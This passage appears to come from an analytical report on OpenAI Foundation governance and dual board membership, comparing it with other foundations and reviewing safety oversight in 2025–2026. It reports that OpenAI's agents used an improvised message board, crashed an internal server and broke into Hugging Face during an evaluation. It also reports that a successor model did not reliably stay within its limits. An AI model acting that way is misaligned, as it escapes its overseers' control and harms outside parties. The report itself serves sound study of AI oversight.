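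Kolter and Christiano each satisfy the first half of this advice, but OpenAI doesn't meet the second half because every voting director of the company is also a director of the Foundation. The advice is good practice rather than law, as the Commission's use of "should" indicates, and the Commission expects trustees who don't follow it to be able to justify their choice.

A trustee may not be paid as a director or employee of the charity's company unless the charity's governing document or another specific authority, such as a Commission order, allows it. A paid chief executive of the company could therefore join the charity's board only with that permission. The Commission warns charities not to use a subsidiary to pay trustees "by the back door".

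The Commission has investigated charities where shared directors caused problems. Farrer & Co's *When your trading subsidiary pays your trustees* describes one case in which the trustees were also the company's directors. They took pay from the company without noticing that the charity had to authorise it, though they did recognise their conflict of interest over a planned share sale. People who sit on both boards may easily see a conflict in a large, unusual deal but miss one in routine matters.

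The Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry* into Delapage Limited describes how a dispute between two trustees led to a breakdown in governance that spread to the charity and both its subsidiaries. The charity's net income fell from £21.2 million in 2007 to £601,000 in 2009. The dispute probably wasn't the only cause, since the charity's income depended on property companies during a financial crisis. But the case is a reasonable answer to the claim that shared directors prevent conflict, because it shows that such directors can also carry a quarrel from one body to another.

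### Mozilla and Anthropic

The Mozilla Foundation, an American charity, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox web browser. Mitchell Baker chaired the Foundation for about two decades and was also the corporation's chief executive from 2005 to 2008 and from 2020 to 2024. In 2025 she left both boards, and Mozilla chose on its own to give the charity and the corporation separate chairs.

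Mozilla's best-known leadership crisis began with protests rather than a dispute between its boards. Brendan Eich resigned as the corporation's chief executive in 2014, less than two weeks after his appointment, because of objections to his donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage. Foundation employees were among those who publicly asked him to resign. As at OpenAI in 2023, staff had more influence on the outcome than the formal rules gave them.

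Anthropic separates the people who choose directors from the directors themselves. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, isn't a charity and has no financial stake in the company. The trust's special class of shares lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, a number designed to grow to a majority. Trustees can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, which rules out its chief executive, Dario Amodei. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and no trustee is known to have joined the company's board. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

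Anthropic's trustees never have to judge a decision they made as company directors. They may also know less about the company, because they depend on managers and the directors they elected for information. As the trust was designed, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Investors can't take away the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares in that way. There is no public record of a dispute between Anthropic and its trustees, so outsiders don't know how the trust would work in one.

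### OpenAI beside the others

The table gives the position for each body. The ownership figures for Hershey are from 2016.

| Body | Share of the company it owns | People on both boards | Who set the limit | Company's chief executive on its board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% at closing | 9 of 11 | Two attorneys general | Yes |
| Hershey Trust | 30%, with 81% of votes | 3 of 10 in 2016, the maximum | Pennsylvania's attorney general | No, in 2016 |
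| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Over 25%, with over 70% of votes | 1 of 10 at Novo Nordisk; normally none | The foundation itself | No |
| Danish recommendations | Varies | Less than a majority | National committee | Allowed |
| English guidance | Usually all | All but one on each board | Charity regulator | Allowed, but pay needs authority |
| Mozilla Foundation | All | No known limit | No outside body | Yes, until 2024 |
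| Anthropic's trust | None | None known | Anthropic | No |

Mozilla and the English charities are the weakest comparisons because they usually own the whole company, so there are no outside shareholders to complain if the directors put the charity first or to gain if they put the company first. The English regulator tolerates shared directors, but it never meant this to apply to a company in which other people own about three-quarters of the shares.

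Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but they are mature businesses, and the charities that control them mainly need them to stay healthy and pay dividends. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles require it to provide a stable basis for its companies. The OpenAI Foundation's mission covers the company's own products, and the foundation may have to delay a product that would make money. No charity in the table has had to do that on a comparable scale.

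The charities also differ in what they can do without the company's help. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has its own chief executive and staff, who can prepare its directors for a dispute. The OpenAI Foundation would need similar support before completely separating the two boards could work.

### Do separate boards perform better?

Researchers know more about foundations as owners than about who should sit on their boards. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) summarises evidence that companies owned by foundations plan for longer, replace managers and directors less often, do more research and survive longer than other companies. It also warns that a weaker profit motive can make these companies careless about costs. The findings cover foundations whose boards are separate from their companies' boards and foundations whose boards are identical to them, so they don't show whether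 the boards should overlap. Copenhagen Business School lists the choice of directors for foundations and their companies among subjects that need more research.

The most direct evidence comes from Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They combined several signs of separation between a foundation and its company, including how much the boards overlapped, into one measure. Companies that were more separate from their foundations performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen proposed that this is because directors who don't run the company act more like owners and judge its managers more objectively.

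Hansmann and Thomsen's result partly supports OpenAI's critics. Their measure includes more than board overlap, and success may make companies more likely to have separate boards. They also measured financial performance, and did not test whether separate boards make it easier for a charity to have its company earn less when necessary.

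## What have the directors on both boards done when the company needed checking?

No director on both boards has publicly opposed management on the Foundation's behalf. The best evidence that OpenAI's directors sometimes hold the company back comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and has no vote at the company. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. At least two directors on both boards sit on that committee and may have supported its requests. For most other occasions since the recapitalization when the company held back, public accounts credit its staff or managers, or don't identify who decided.

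| Occasion | Who decided, as far as is known | What directors did, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | The nonprofit's board | Approved it unanimously |
| Two formal requests to delay a model, before May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee | Kolter described them; nobody has published the votes of the committee's dual directors |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | The company's staff, up to the attack | OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation |
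| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | The company's managers, by their own account | Altman spoke for the company as chief executive |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | Nothing public; Paul Christiano had not yet joined |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | Nothing public |

### The vote on the recapitalization

In 2025 the nonprofit's board had to decide whether to exchange its claim on all profits above the investors' caps for ordinary shares and a warrant. None of the directors sat on both boards yet, but eight of the nine were about to.

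OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the board and that the vote was unanimous. The advisers' names, the value they put on the charity's claim, and whether Altman voted are not public. Taylor mentioned neither the vote nor the advice when he announced the deal. There is no public sign that the board formed a committee to negotiate for the charity alone, the safeguard that Delaware's Supreme Court suggested in *Weinberger*.

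The nonprofit may not have had its own lawyers. When OpenAI defended its plans to California in May 2025, lawyers from Jenner & Block and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz wrote on behalf of the whole organisation. A lawyer from the business later signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit. Separate lawyers could still have advised the board privately.

According to the same letter, the nonprofit's directors had already commissioned an outside valuation in 2019, when they moved assets into the new for-profit arm in return for a capped stake. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of outside advisers that included Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union. Its task was to recommend how the charity should use its money, not to judge how much it should receive.

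The directors were under pressure to agree. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change soon. A director could reasonably have concluded that refusing would damage the mission as well as the business.

The charity ended up with a much more valuable stake than the press had predicted, and it kept control of the business. Not For Private Gain calculated that the $30 billion stake reported in January 2025 would have been between 9 and 19 percent of the business, depending on the valuation. The final stake was 26 percent, so a rising valuation explains only part of the increase in value.

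It is unclear how much of this the directors won for the charity. OpenAI credited the decision to keep control to the board's deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" because of those talks and was better for them. This counts in favour of the states' review, but it also means the directors had been ready to go ahead with a plan that outsiders then improved.

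Kolter, the only director who would not join the company's board, supported the final terms, as did the directors who would. The vote is therefore a poor test of how the overlap affects directors' decisions.

### Kolter's testimony

Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for data before a final review had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

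This sworn testimony from someone directly involved contradicts the suggestion in the *OpenAI Report Card* that the committee merely "exists on paper". Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, called the testimony encouraging and rated the company compliant with the paragraph that lets the committee demand safeguards.

The committee's requests may also be evidence that dual directors have restrained the company. The committee's publicly identified members at the time were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone. If those three approved a request by vote, at least one dual director must have supported it. But the committee may have had other members, and Kolter could have made the requests without a vote.

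In the testimony that the group quotes, Kolter didn't say which models were delayed, when, why or for how long. He has led the committee since September 2024, so both requests may predate the recapitalization and the present pair of boards. He also described requests, though the committee can give orders. Managers' acceptance of a request doesn't show how they would respond to an order to stop a release they badly wanted.

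The committee gets most of its information from the company. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and that Kolter described their teams. Kolter also confirmed in court that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

Kolter was asked about two safety teams that OpenAI had disbanded, one working on controlling highly capable AI and the other on preparing for AGI. He replied that other teams were doing some of that research. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after two safety teams were disbanded, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Kolter's answer may well be accurate, and he was in a better position than Campbell to know what happened later. But nobody has said whether his committee reviewed either decision,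 although its remit covers the company's safety practices.

Musk's claims concerned how OpenAI changed from a charity into a business, so the verdict against him doesn't settle whether the committee is an effective check. He said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI researchers later revealed that the company's agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May, the day Kolter testified, so his testimony doesn't cover this incident, the committee's hardest test.

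OpenAI's staff made every decision on the public timeline before the July attack. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither board is known to have taken part in these decisions.

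Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum sets a mission-only rule for safety matters. It doesn't mention the engineers who decide whether to restart a test, so its protection depends on important decisions reaching the directors. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8 because of the year's incidents, but it didn't identify any director who had put profit ahead of safety.

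OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on 21 July and said the committee would oversee the investigation. That day it also announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. There is no public record of what the committee asked for or whether it ordered any changes. The Foundation's most visible later step was appointing Christiano to the board and the committee in September.

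Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. He also said a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. By that standard, how soon the committee heard about the May and June warnings matters as much as how well it supervised the investigation afterwards.

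Separate directors would not solve this problem by themselves. Tasha McCauley, one of the outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, testified that she and her colleagues lacked confidence that they "were informed and could make informed decisions". They did not serve on a second OpenAI board, but they still depended on managers for information.

### The training pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused a significant number of training and evaluation workloads involving Astra, its newest model, which the company thought might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. The workloads could resume once they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

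OpenAI paused again in September. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, described halting training and evaluation of the company's most capable models for safety and security work "at a real competitive cost". Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that the essay was credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. Brockman also said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

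All of these accounts come from managers, who present the pauses as the company's own decisions. If Altman ordered the pauses, a director on both boards restrained the company, but he did so as its chief executive. The pauses are good evidence that management will accept some commercial loss for safety. They are weaker evidence of oversight, because a careful chief executive could have ordered them without consulting either board. Bonta's office was also investigating the Hugging Face attack by early September, which gave managers another reason to be careful.

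The decisions to restart would reveal more about the directors, because the company had a strong commercial reason to resume quickly after the August pause. The committee's remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee agreed that the new safeguards were good enough before the largest run resumed.

### Releasing one Astra and shelving another

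On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

OpenAI's published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, were little help with this decision. The company had last updated them in April 2025 and had planned to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found in early September that the company had not added them. The rules also predated the recapitalization, so they didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

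Without a published standard, the committee's judgment mattered more than usual. Kolter's testimony implies that models normally go to the committee for a final review, so it probably reviewed Astra. The committee's conclusion, any conditions it set and any dissent are not public. Kolter was its only known member at the time who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's.

Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), described internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its limits. Christiano was on the committee by then, but nothing public connects him or the committee to the decision. The decision would be the best example of the Foundation's control working if the committee insisted on it, but if managers had already decided,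 they may only have informed the committee.

### What Taylor said the Foundation is for

Taylor testified in the same trial as Kolter. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it didn't. He said the company "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization".

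Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit isn't supposed to do safety research itself. But it objects that Taylor gave the company the job of ensuring safety and described the Foundation as merely a grantmaker, when the agreements with the states make the Foundation responsible for overseeing the company's safety decisions. The group sees this as a worrying sign of how people inside OpenAI think of the nonprofit.

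The question was about research staff, however, and Taylor's answer was broadly accurate. The company employs the safety researchers, and the Foundation's directors review their work. When he announced the recapitalization, Taylor wrote that the Foundation controlled the business and called the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. One answer under questioning is weak evidence that he had forgotten this.

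Still, other descriptions of the Foundation emphasise its grants. On its website, the OpenAI Foundation presents its work as three programmes, including one on curing diseases and one on AI resilience. Taylor also testified that the recapitalization let the Foundation do more because it could sell equity to pay for work such as Alzheimer's research (Lopatto, 2026). The Foundation has hired people to make grants but, as far as is publicly known, nobody to help the committee oversee the company. This is stronger evidence for the critics' view than Taylor's wording.

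### Decisions about money

The Safety and Security Committee has no obvious role in commercial decisions, so the charity depends on the full board for those. At least four occasions since the recapitalization have put the interests of the company, its directors or its investors close to those of the charity.

One decision that needed checking was OpenAI's deal to buy computing capacity from Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card*, citing trial documents, reports that D'Angelo held Cerebras equity, as Altman and Brockman did. D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 makes him one of the more plausible dissenters on the board. Whether he recused himself from the Cerebras decision is not public.

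In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that if all of the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 percent to 22.3 percent. The Foundation hasn't said whether it examined the price independently of the company.

OpenAI reportedly proposed in July that several AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake. It hasn't clarified whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the Foundation's. The Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3 percent to about 21.2 percent if the company issued new shares, or to 17.3 percent if the Foundation supplied the whole 5 percent. In the second case, Microsoft and the other investors would bear none of the cost.

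A smaller case concerns RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The Foundation became a founding partner in June, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute through their businesses. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation shouldn't pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. Helping workers plausibly serves the mission, so the grant doesn't look improper in itself. A better test of the directors' independence is whether anyone at the Foundation asked the company to pay.

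### The annual report

Paragraph 17 of the California memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. Delaware's terms include the same requirement, although the state's ordinary law doesn't require public benefit corporations to report to the public.

If the year ran from the recapitalization, the first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and none seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI could argue that "annually" allows it to report after the end of its first full calendar year, as many companies do, so the delay isn't clearly a breach. But OpenAI has apparently not yet used its main public report to explain how directors manage their two sets of duties.

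The report might not cover that subject when it comes out. The requirement concerns progress towards the mission, and the company could meet it by describing products, research and grants. The group Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to describe occasions when directors' duties had conflicted and what they decided. It also asked when the committee had intervened, how it learned of safety incidents, what staff and money it had, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's February contract with the Pentagon.

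The company writes this report about itself, so a short, separate statement from the committee would be better evidence of oversight than a longer company report.

### Agreement or deference?

OpenAI's supporters can interpret the lack of visible conflict as a sign that the two bodies want the same things. Kolter met no resistance, managers paused valuable work, and the company postponed a planned release. When Christiano joined, he said the other directors took the risks seriously, which also supports this view. If managers already care about safety, directors will seldom need to overrule them. Good boards also settle most disagreements before a vote, and private companies rarely publish their minutes.

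Critics can attribute the same facts to the overlap between the boards. Directors who helped set the company's strategy may not ask the questions that would reveal a problem, and managers have no reason to resist a committee that asks little of them. The warnings in May and June are the best evidence for this view, because staff kept making decisions about a growing danger and the public record contains no sign that a director intervened.

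The evidence supports OpenAI best on model releases, where a named director has described specific interventions under oath. No comparable account exists for training, internal testing or the charity's finances. That doesn't prove the directors did nothing in those areas, but OpenAI holds the records and could release dates and outcomes without revealing technical secrets, so outsiders needn't assume the missing evidence is favourable.

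Several kinds of record would help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | What genuine shared aims would look like | What a weak check would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The two formal delays | Managers planned to release; the committee found a problem and they waited | Staff had already recommended waiting |
| Incident reports to the committee | It heard of the May and June warnings promptly and replied | It first heard after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
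| Restart and release decisions | The committee tested the safeguards and sometimes added conditions | It received a finished decision to approve |
| Requests for the Foundation's consent | Separate advice led to changed terms or an occasional refusal | The same papers and advisers served both boards |

Records written at the time would be more reliable than explanations prepared for a trial or an annual report. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general in 2025 to insist that the committee document its important decisions as it made them, including evidence that it had considered only the mission. Whether the attorneys general did so isn't public. Lawyers could now obtain some of these records without OpenAI's cooperation. The Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI with a formal demand for documents on its safety incidents on 14 October, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and Bonta's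 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could lead to similar requests in court.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Kolter and Christiano could use the findings to check what managers tell them, provided the assessors can report a serious concern directly to the committee.
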